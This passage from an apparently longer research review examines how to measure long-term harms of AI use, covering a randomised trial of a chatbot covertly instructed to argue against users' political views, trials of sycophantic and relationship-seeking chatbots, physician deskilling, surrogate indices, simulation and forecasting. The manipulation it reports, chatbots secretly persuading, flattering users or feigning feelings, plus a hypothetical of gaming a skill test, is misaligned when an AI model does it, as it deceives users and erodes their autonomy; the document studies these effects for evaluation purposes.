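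They acknowledge that repeated use can also help people learn, manage a difficult task or feel less lonely, and say the comparison identifies mechanisms to investigate "rather than assuming that repeated AI use is harmful". They cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others and little or no difference for the rest. The average effect could therefore be near zero even if a minority do badly.

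Li and colleagues want developers to stop concluding that a system is safe for sustained use just because testers found no unacceptable answers. Tests with simulated users can show that a model keeps flattering someone, but finding out whether flattery makes people dependent requires studying real people. To keep the cost reasonable, they would ask for more evidence about a persistent personal adviser than about a tool for one isolated task. This is a good argument about what output tests leave out, but it doesn't establish that daily use does harm, which only studies of users can do.

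### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to push users' opinions in one direction. To see how well this would work, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot platform, with web search and voice features like those of commercial assistants. Registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups for another eight weeks:

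- In the covert group, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group used the same chatbot without that instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

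| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

(A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) The covert effect is so small that the 1 point could be zero. A shift was barely detectable, and only on the finer three-question scale.

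The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the argument, so the researchers put an economics story and suggested economic topics on everyone's home page. They estimate that reaching the share exposed by the end would have taken 11 more weeks without these changes.

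The argument's rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who encountered the argument, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the argument encountered it more than twice as often as those with few, but their views did not shift more. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a sustained debate.

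The open conversation also looks stronger because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment on the same platform, a chatbot's favourable account of social media shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.22, still six times the covert effect.

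A persuasion test before release resembles the open conversation, so it would have suggested a 21-point shift for a chatbot that shifted users by about 1 point in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluators also measure how often persuasive content reaches users. This supports OpenAI's view that monitoring after release suits influence campaigns better than testing beforehand, though the monitoring would have to include what OpenAI's own chatbot tells people.

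The covert group was more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, but a company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would presumably lose more customers.

The trial's main weakness is that it covered a single issue that gets little political attention, on which Velez and colleagues expected opinions to be easy to move. They would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue. The participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances than usual to persuade them. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train the model itself to be more persuasive. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election. Because the trial tested a deliberate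 campaign, it can't show whether an assistant that habitually agrees with people makes them more extreme or more credulous over the years.

### Loneliness and attachment to chatbots

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the best-known trials of emotional dependence, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

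People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but this finding is observational. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have wanted more conversation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how using one compares with not using one.

Three later trials made different comparisons. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal calculations so that it did more or less to build a relationship with the user, for instance by joking and claiming to have feelings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed users' views with a neutral one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social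 Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants.

| Trial | People | Length | Groups compared | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | Four weeks | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI | Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher out of 100; no detectable effect on emotional or social health |
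| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people in the United States | Three weeks | Affirming and neutral AI | Satisfaction with social interactions was 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7; no detectable change in time spent with others |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users | Two weeks | No AI for 14 days and no AI for one day | Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more; no significant effect on mood or wider well-being |

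These are small effects. Someone of average loneliness whose score fell by 0.10 standard deviations would pass only about 4 people in 100.

Kirk and colleagues found that people became more attached to relationship-seeking AI even as its appeal faded. At first they rated it 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding AI, one more person showed this pattern. Developers who train models on people's first reactions may therefore overestimate how much users will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

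But people's health did not differ measurably between the two kinds of AI. The confidence interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect over four weeks is unlikely. The main weakness is that participants talked to the AI for only five to ten minutes each weekday, much less than someone who spends every evening with a chatbot.

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people seemed to judge their friends against the chatbot. Participants with the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI, on a seven-point scale. With the affirming AI, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the lower satisfaction. The researchers had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome, so another team should repeat the result before anyone relies on it. In a separate experiment,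 54.6% of 500 people preferred the affirming chatbot after trying an affirming, a neutral and a challenging one, so letting users choose would not remove the effect.

Zhao and colleagues studied people who mostly used ChatGPT to get things done. Without AI, participants met more people in person, and some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Their reported working hours didn't change significantly. Reduced human contact is a less obvious danger than attachment to a companion chatbot, since someone can lose a little contact just by getting a quick answer from AI.

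The trial's weakest point is uneven dropout. Of those who gave up AI for two weeks, 14% dropped out, compared with 26% of those who gave it up for a day. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. Participants also knew that they had given up AI, and had agreed beforehand to do so for $40 a week. Finally, the effects of stopping for two weeks may not be the reverse of the effects of starting, because people who break a routine might make a special effort to see friends.

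*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that in a trial among university students, loneliness fell slightly faster over a semester among those offered an AI mental-health programme, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the games proved more habit-forming than Replika.

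Whether a chatbot helps can depend on what its users would otherwise have done. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from the University of British Columbia, describes an experiment with first-year students. Texting with a stranger helped more with loneliness, but the chatbot appeared to ease negative mood, and the researchers found no sign that it made anyone lonelier. A chatbot could therefore help a student who would otherwise be alone, yet still be a poor substitute for company.

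### Year-long studies without random assignment

Researchers have followed users of companion chatbots for about a year, but without controlling who used them. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who remained heavily engaged tended to have lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person.

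These links are statistical and don't establish cause, because Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. Someone might have lost a partner, become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. Chatbot use a year earlier didn't directly predict later well-being once the analysis accounted for current use and earlier well-being. The study also lost 63% of its participants, which could skew the results if those who left were unusually happy or unusually unwell.

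In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, and their results depended on the measure. People who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

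These studies make it plausible that loneliness leads people to use chatbots and that using chatbots also makes people lonelier. If both happen, comparing heavy and light users will exaggerate the harm chatbots cause. The randomised trials avoid this problem, but they lasted only weeks.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas. Doctors still did some examinations without the software, so the researchers could compare unassisted work in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

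| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The share fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Nineteen doctors with an average of 28 years' experience did the examinations. The study is observational, and the patients differed between the two periods: 62% were women before and 55% after. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so that difference alone should have raised the share. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several such factors and still found a decline, but they didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which could matter a great deal.

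Doctors with decades of practice lost a fifth of their detection rate within only three months, so a change in attention may explain the drop better than a loss of knowledge. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when detection software was running. If doctors carried that habit into unassisted work, they might recover quickly once they knew about it. Researchers could test this by removing the software for several months and measuring detection again.

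The software also has benefits, although estimates of their size vary. In a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. But a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital found no benefit, and the unit stopped using its system.

Whether patients gain overall depends on how often the software is available. Suppose AI raises the Polish doctors' original 28.4% by 21%, to about 34.4%, while their unassisted rate falls to 22.4%. If *s* is the share of examinations with AI, the centre finds as many patients with adenomas as before when

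34.4*s* + 22.4(1 − *s*) = 28.4,

which gives *s* = 0.5. A centre that used AI in more than half of its examinations would do better than before, and one that used it less often would do worse. The true gain may be smaller, because Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors' unassisted work had already declined in some of the earlier trials, which would make AI look better by comparison. If the gain were half as large, the break-even share would be two-thirds. A long breakdown would be harmful in either case.

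The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of how clinicians perform without AI after getting used to it, and found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The review calls that result an early signal, since seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could also explain it. The result is compatible with the hypothetical radiologists who lose a percentage point a year, but it can't establish that rate.

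To show how AI affects learning, an experiment has to test people without AI after they have practised with it, because measurements taken while they work are not enough. Zhou cites a 2025 experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain engagement than people who wrote without AI tools. The ChatGPT users may have learned less, or saved effort on a task they could already do.

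In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants who had gone 14 days without AI felt more competent than the comparison group two weeks after the trial ended, by 0.18 standard deviations. The difference hadn't been significant at the end of the 14 days, so it might have taken time to develop. But confidence is a poor guide to skill, and a person who practised with AI could feel more or less able than a test would show.

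Losing a skill is also different from never acquiring it. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas without AI, so each centre had an earlier record to compare with. Trainees who start with AI have no such record, so researchers would have to assign some at random to learn without it and later test everyone without it, perhaps several times over the years of training.

### Whether the effects grow with time

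Even the persuasion trial lasted only eight weeks, so none of these experiments measures harm over years. Their most useful evidence about long-term harm is whether an effect grew during the trial.

In the persuasion trial, seven weekly surveys found no significant effect and no clear upward trend. This is some evidence against a steady drift in opinion, but it is weaker than it seems. Many people in the covert group first met the argument in the last three weeks, so little exposure could have accumulated before then.

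The evidence on social life gives more reason for concern. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the difference in daily socialising widened over the two weeks. Two weeks after people could use AI again, loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations lower among those who answered the follow-up. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer also benefited more from stopping. This would be consistent with AI use displacing more human contact as it becomes a habit. But the trial did not randomise how long people had held their accounts, and early adopters may differ from others in many ways. How many minutes people spent with AI each day made no difference to the effect, which is hard to reconcile with a simple build-up of harm.

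In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. They may have been reacting to the coming loss rather than becoming steadily more dependent.

Of the harms that might develop over years, small losses of human contact have the most support from these trials. The evidence that covert remarks could gradually change political opinion on a mass scale is weaker. The colonoscopy result needs a randomised study before it can be treated as a rate of skill loss.

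Rare harms are a separate difficulty. Take the earlier example of the assistant whose flattery leads one user in 10,000 each year to stop taking a necessary medicine. In a four-week trial with 2,028 people, the expected number of such cases would be

2,028 × (4/52) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.016,

so the trial would have less than a 2% chance of including even one. An average effect near zero therefore can't rule out a serious harm to a small minority.

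### Children, institutions and universal use

The large trials of persuasion and attachment studied voters and other adults, who grew up before chatbots existed. Participants who gave up ChatGPT already knew how to ask a colleague for help or keep a conversation going. A child who has always asked a chatbot first may not have learned these things. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, so the concern is no longer hypothetical. But a month-long trial with ten-year-olds would reveal little about how they manage friendships at 25, and few parents would let researchers control their child's AI use for fifteen years.

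Effects on institutions are hard to study for a different reason: there are few institutions to compare. Researchers can assign a thousand people to different chatbots, but hospitals decide whether to close training programmes, so a trial of that effect would have to compare hospitals. Suppose researchers persuaded 40 hospitals to take part and gave AI to half of them. If 10 of the 20 with AI later closed their training programmes, compared with 5 of the 20 without it, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. Hospitals also copy one another and follow the same regulators, so their decisions wouldn't be independent.

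Saturation, when nearly everyone uses AI, adds another effect that ordinary trials miss. A person's loneliness may depend on how many of the people around them use AI, as well as on their own use. Let *b* be the effect of a person's own use, *p* the share of other people who use AI, and *c* the effect of raising that share from 0 to 1. A user's loneliness then changes by *b* + *cp*, and a non-user's by *cp*. If users and non-users in a trial live among the same people, the difference between the two groups is *b*, so the trial doesn't measure *cp*.

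Suppose *b* is 0.10 standard deviations, which assumes that starting to use AI has exactly the opposite effect of giving it up in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. If *c* is 0.30, going from a society without AI to one where everybody uses it would increase loneliness by 0.40 standard deviations, four times the trial's estimate. This could happen if friends became harder to reach because they too were talking to chatbots. If AI instead gave people more free time to see one another, *c* might be −0.10, and the two effects would cancel out.

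Zhao and colleagues point out that non-users are becoming scarce, which makes it harder to study what happens when people start using AI. They recommend temporarily taking AI away from users instead. That solves the problem of finding participants, but when one person stops using AI, their friends keep using it. To estimate *c*, researchers would have to take AI away from whole schools or workplaces at once, so that people who stopped could turn to others who had also stopped.

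## Estimating long-term harm from early measurements

The chatbot trials lasted weeks, so the effects of ten years of use must be predicted from early measurements. The simplest method is to extend the trend in a straight line. In the trial of covert persuasion, users' support for a basic income shifted by about 1 percentage point over eight weeks. Ten years contain about 65 eight-week periods, so this method gives a shift of about 65 points.

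The same measurement also fits a curve that levels off near 1.2 points. On such a curve, the shift after *t* weeks is

*L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/4)),

where *L* is the final shift and 4 weeks is the time constant, the time it takes to get about 63% of the way to *L*. At eight weeks the part in brackets is 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.865, so a shift of 1 point gives *L* = 1/0.865 ≈ 1.16.

| Time | Straight line | Curve that levels off | Difference |
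|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.5 points | 0.73 points | 0.23 points |
| 8 weeks | 1 point | 1 point | None |
| 16 weeks | 2 points | 1.14 points | 0.86 points |
| 1 year | 6.5 points | 1.16 points | 5.3 points |
| 10 years | 65 points | 1.16 points | 64 points |

An extra survey at week 4 would hardly help researchers choose between the two predictions. The estimate by Velez and colleagues had a standard error of 1.36 points. With that precision, researchers would have an 80% chance of telling the predictions apart only once they differed by about 3.8 points, which happens around week 40. A survey after a year would therefore separate them, provided people kept using their assigned chatbots.

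The eight-week estimate is also uncertain. The confidence interval for the 1-point shift ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and extending those two values linearly gives changes of −104 and 240 points after ten years. Support can't change by more than 100 points, so neither trend could stay linear for the full ten years, but the eight-week result doesn't show when it would change.

Forgetting is one reason to expect the shift in opinion to level off. In the trial's side experiment, about 60% of a chatbot's effect on opinions remained after three weeks. If each week's influence faded at that rate, forgetting would eventually offset new influence, and the shift would stop growing at about 1.3 points. But if some of the influence never faded, that part would keep adding up.

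Online companies face the same problem when they change a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools the knowledge of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Google found that the effects of showing more or fewer adverts grow quickly and then level off. On social media, a change in how posts are ranked takes about a month to have half of its long-term effect on the number of daily users. If that effect follows a curve like the one above, a one-week trial would capture only about 15% of the long-term effect. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and one year. Levelling off therefore seems common, but it can take much longer than eight weeks.

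The experts considered it rare for an effect to change direction. In 200 Netflix trials, the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same decision 95% of the time. But an effect did reverse at Facebook, which gave a random group of users a feed with fewer checks on the quality of posts. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Companies also tend to end trials with very bad early results, so their long trials are a biased sample. Companies mostly measure activity and revenue, which may change differently over time from loneliness or skill.

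### Heart drugs that improved the wrong measurement

Instead of extending a trend, researchers can use a surrogate outcome, which is an early measurement of something else that predicts the later harm. Blood pressure is a well-tested example. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) explains that lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but that trials have repeatedly shown it prevents heart attacks and strokes. The maker of a new blood-pressure drug therefore only has to show that the drug lowers blood pressure.

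People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these heartbeats would also save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they do. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial included only patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to one of the drugs, then randomly assigned each patient to receive either the drug or a placebo.

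| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

These final figures, summarised by Journal Watch, cover an average of ten months. The researchers had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, as doctors expected, and irregular heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs must also have harmed patients in some other way. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves an early measurement linked to better results but makes the results worse.

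*Reporting bias in medical research* describes an earlier warning, a 1980 trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared with one in the placebo group. The investigators attributed the deaths to chance. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993. An AI company could leave a similar gap in the evidence if it ended a trial of a discontinued product and kept the data private.

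CAST is an extreme case, but surrogates often make treatments look better than they are. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate health benefits by more than 40%.

### The surrogate index

A single early measurement can easily miss part of a treatment's effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several of them into one prediction. Their method has three steps:

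1. Find past data on people for whom researchers know both the early measurements *S* and the late outcome *Y*.
2. Use those data to learn *h*(*s*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*], the average late outcome among people whose early measurements were *s*. This function is the surrogate index.
3. Run a short trial, calculate *h*(*S*) for everyone in it, and subtract the average for untreated people from the average for treated people.

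The difference is the estimated long-term effect. The past data don't have to include anyone who received the treatment, so researchers studying AI could use records from before chatbots existed.

The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. In the table, *W* records whether a person received the treatment, *X* is background characteristics such as age, and *P* records whether the person is in the trial or in the past data. *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the person's late outcomes with and without the treatment, and *S*(1) and *S*(0) are the corresponding early measurements. ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

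| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | In the trial, among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would do with or without it | *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)), given *X* |
| Surrogacy | In the trial, once *S* and *X* are known, knowing who got the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of *Y* | *W* ⊥ *Y*, given *S* and *X* |
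| Comparability | People with the same *S* and *X* have the same range of late outcomes in the trial and in the past data | *P* ⊥ *Y*, given *S* and *X* |

When background characteristics matter, *h* depends on them too. Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. Surrogacy failed in CAST, where the drugs reduced the beats that predicted death but raised the death rate. Comparability could fail if researchers learned the index from adults and applied it to children. Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets can't show whether the three assumptions hold, so researchers need other evidence.

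### A test with nine years of employment records

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the late 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, staff had offered it to 4,405 randomly chosen people and withheld it from 1,040. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

The researchers then set this result aside and tried to estimate it from early records. They built the index with data from 13,725 people in three other places, using early records of jobs, earnings and welfare payments, and applied it to the early records from Riverside. They compared the resulting estimate with a naive one, which assumes that the average effect so far will last for the whole nine years.

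| Early data used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| Actual effect over nine years | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

With 18 months of data, the index's estimate was almost exactly right, with a standard error of only 0.6. The naive estimate was nearly twice the true effect because the programme's benefits faded. But with three months of data, the index's estimate was less than a fifth of the true effect.

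The researchers had the full records, so they could also test the assumptions. With 18 months of data, they found no sign that surrogacy had failed. Comparability did fail, since people in Riverside later worked slightly less than people elsewhere with the same early records. This probably had little effect on the estimate, because a gap shared by treated and untreated people cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other.

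The result still depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same 18 months of data would be compatible with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points. The researchers also needed nine years of results to know that 18 months was long enough. They propose building a library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme, but no such library exists for the effects of AI on its users.

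The method has also been less accurate elsewhere. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested it on nine trials in poorer countries, including trials of cash grants and deworming, that measured results 5 to 20 years later. On average it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, which they attribute partly to missing surrogates. Missing surrogates could also lead an index to underestimate harm from AI.

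### An invented example: accountants who lose skill

Take a large accounting firm that randomly gives half of its junior accountants an AI assistant. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A year later, everyone takes a skill test without AI, and the AI users score 4 points lower. Older records show that each 10-point fall in the test predicts 3 percentage points more errors five years later. The index therefore predicts an increase of

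4 × 3/10 = 1.2 percentage points.

This prediction would be wrong in each of the following situations:

| What happens | Predicted change in errors | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Employers stop training juniors, which adds 5 points | +1.2 | +6.2 |
| The assistant catches old kinds of mistake, which removes 2 points | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| A third of the link between scores and errors was really due to motivation | +1.2 | +0.8 |
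| Users go on losing 4 points of skill a year for five years | +1.2 | +6.0 |

The test score would not capture the harm caused if employers stop training juniors. Firms might decide that an AI assistant can do the juniors' work, and five years later they would have too few experienced people to check the accounts. Even a five-year trial at this firm could miss this, because if the firm cancelled training for everyone, error rates in both groups would rise by 5 points and the difference between them would still be 1.2 points. To detect the harm, researchers would have to assign whole firms to use AI or not, and record how many juniors each firm trained.

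The assistant that catches mistakes lowers users' skill but improves their accounts, a surrogate paradox in which the outcome is beneficial. A regulator who relied on the skill test alone might restrict a product that was helping.

Motivated people may score well and also make fewer mistakes for other reasons. AI could lower their scores without changing their motivation. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that hidden causes like motivation can make an index overestimate long-term effects, even if the whole effect passes through the early measurements. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for this situation.

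Continuing use is the hardest problem to avoid with AI. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier surrogate methods estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments. People may use an AI assistant for the rest of their careers, whereas a job-training course ends. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change keeps affecting users after the experiment, which violates the usual surrogacy assumption.

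These errors can be large. In tests on artificial data, *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) found that the index was about 19% too low when a fifth of an effect bypassed the surrogates, and about 40% too low when two-fifths did. In one test with a misleading surrogate, the index gave an effect of −0.09 when the true effect was 0.41, though a diagnostic check caught that mistake every time.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company tries to improve it. One expert told Sigerson and colleagues that users who are active after 7 days might also tend to be active after 60, but that a company could raise 7-day activity just by sending a notification every seventh day. An AI developer could likewise train an assistant to rehearse the questions in a skill test with users. Their scores would recover, but their accounts would contain as many errors as before.

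### Checking an index against later results

The experts in the workshop agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long experiments. Even one or a few would help. The accounting firm could follow its first group for five years and compare the errors it counted with the 1.2 points it had predicted. If the prediction held, the firm would have more reason to trust the index for its next assistant.

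Indices have sometimes passed such checks. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. Checking across many trials is better, because an index can be right once by luck. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) examines whether COVID-19 vaccines' effects on antibodies match their effects on infections across trials.

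AI makes checking the index slower and less certain. By the time a five-year check finishes, the firm will have replaced the assistant several times, and the new assistants may affect skill differently. Researchers could get an earlier answer by testing whether three-month results predict one-year results. If they do, that would support using the index over one year, but it wouldn't guarantee that the index works over ten.

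### Simulating a profession without juniors

No past data exist on what happens when AI takes over most of the junior work in a profession, so a surrogate index can't predict the effects. Researchers can instead simulate them by writing down rules for how people and organisations behave and calculating the results.

A simple simulation starts with 10,000 accountants. Every year 4% of them leave and 400 juniors join, so the total stays the same. The table shows what happens if firms hire fewer juniors.

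| Juniors joining each year | Accountants after 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 9,800 | About 8,300 | About 6,500 |
| None | 9,600 | About 6,600 | About 2,900 |

If the intake of junior accountants halves, the total number of accountants will be down only 2% after a year, while the number of new juniors will be down 50%. A simulation can show this difference and so help researchers choose an early measurement, even if its long-term numbers are rough.

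These numbers are fairly reliable once the intake is known, because they depend mostly on arithmetic and how long people stay in the job. Whether firms will halve their intake is much harder to predict, because it depends on wages, the law and how well AI does the work. Whether 6,500 accountants would be too few is also uncertain, since AI might leave less for them to do.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) also used simulation in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They combined it with two survey experiments to study whether chatbots could persuade large numbers of voters more cheaply than ordinary campaigns, taking into account that a voter has to receive a message as well as accept it.

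The covert persuasion trial shows how far wrong an estimate can go at each of these steps. A crude model might multiply the 60% of users who encountered the argument by the 0.36 standard deviation effect of one open conversation, giving 0.22 standard deviations, about six times the effect that Velez and colleagues measured. This calculation assumes that a passing remark persuades as much as a whole debate. The 60% was also hard to foresee, since Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument.

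That trial is a good model for validating a simulation. Researchers should publish the simulation's predictions before they see a trial's results, then compare the two. They can also run the simulation on data up to an earlier year, such as hiring records up to 2015, and check its predictions for the following decade. If they already knew the results when they built the simulation, agreement is much weaker evidence, because they could have adjusted the rules until the output matched.

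AI models could also simulate the users and produce ten years of conversations in a day. But researchers don't yet know how real people change over ten years, so they couldn't tell whether the simulated users changed realistically.

### Forecasts that someone can score

Structured forecasting means asking people for probabilities under a fixed procedure. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues is an example. Forecasters can also split a long prediction into steps. For the accountants, they might see a 60% chance that most firms give junior work to AI by 2031, a 30% chance that those firms then halve their intake, and a 50% chance that errors rise as a result. Together these give

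0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9%.

Splitting the prediction into separate estimates lets people see exactly where they disagree, but small errors in those estimates compound. If each of the three estimates were 10 percentage points too low, the true chance would be about 17%, nearly double the predicted chance.

Forecasts of rare disasters are very hard to validate. The experts in that survey put the chance of a catastrophe from concentration of power by September 2030 at 18% if companies and governments took no new measures. If they do take new measures, nobody can score the forecast. If they don't, and no catastrophe happens, that would be only weak evidence for a forecast of 1% over the experts' 18%, because the outcome is just 1.2 times as likely under the lower forecast (0.99/0.82).

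Questions with frequent, measurable answers are more useful for checking forecasters. Researchers could ask how many junior accountants firms will hire next year, how many hospitals will still train radiologists to work without AI, and what share of users will ask a chatbot before a colleague. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. An average over fifty questions is a much better guide to a forecaster's accuracy than the score on any single question.

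Short-term questions can also reveal mistakes early. Cotra's forecast of how long a task AI agents could complete needed a large correction within two months. A forecast about 2050 may contain a mistake just as large, and nobody will notice for decades unless it includes predictions for the years in between.

A good record on one-year forecasts doesn't prove that someone can forecast thirty years ahead. Researchers could measure how quickly accuracy declines over longer periods by asking the same people for forecasts one, three and five years ahead and scoring each set when its date arrives. If the five-year forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change, evaluators would have little reason to rely on those people's forecasts for 2050.

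## Monitoring harm across many generations of models

Researchers can check a surrogate outcome or a long-range forecast only if someone is still collecting data when the long-term outcomes occur. Drug and chemical regulators have run this kind of long-term monitoring for decades, and have detected some harms within a year and others only after a generation.

### Drugs after approval

Drug trials before approval are too short and too small to reveal every side effect. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an estimate that a new drug has a 20% chance of receiving a severe new warning or being withdrawn within 25 years. Half of the new warnings came after a drug's first seven years.

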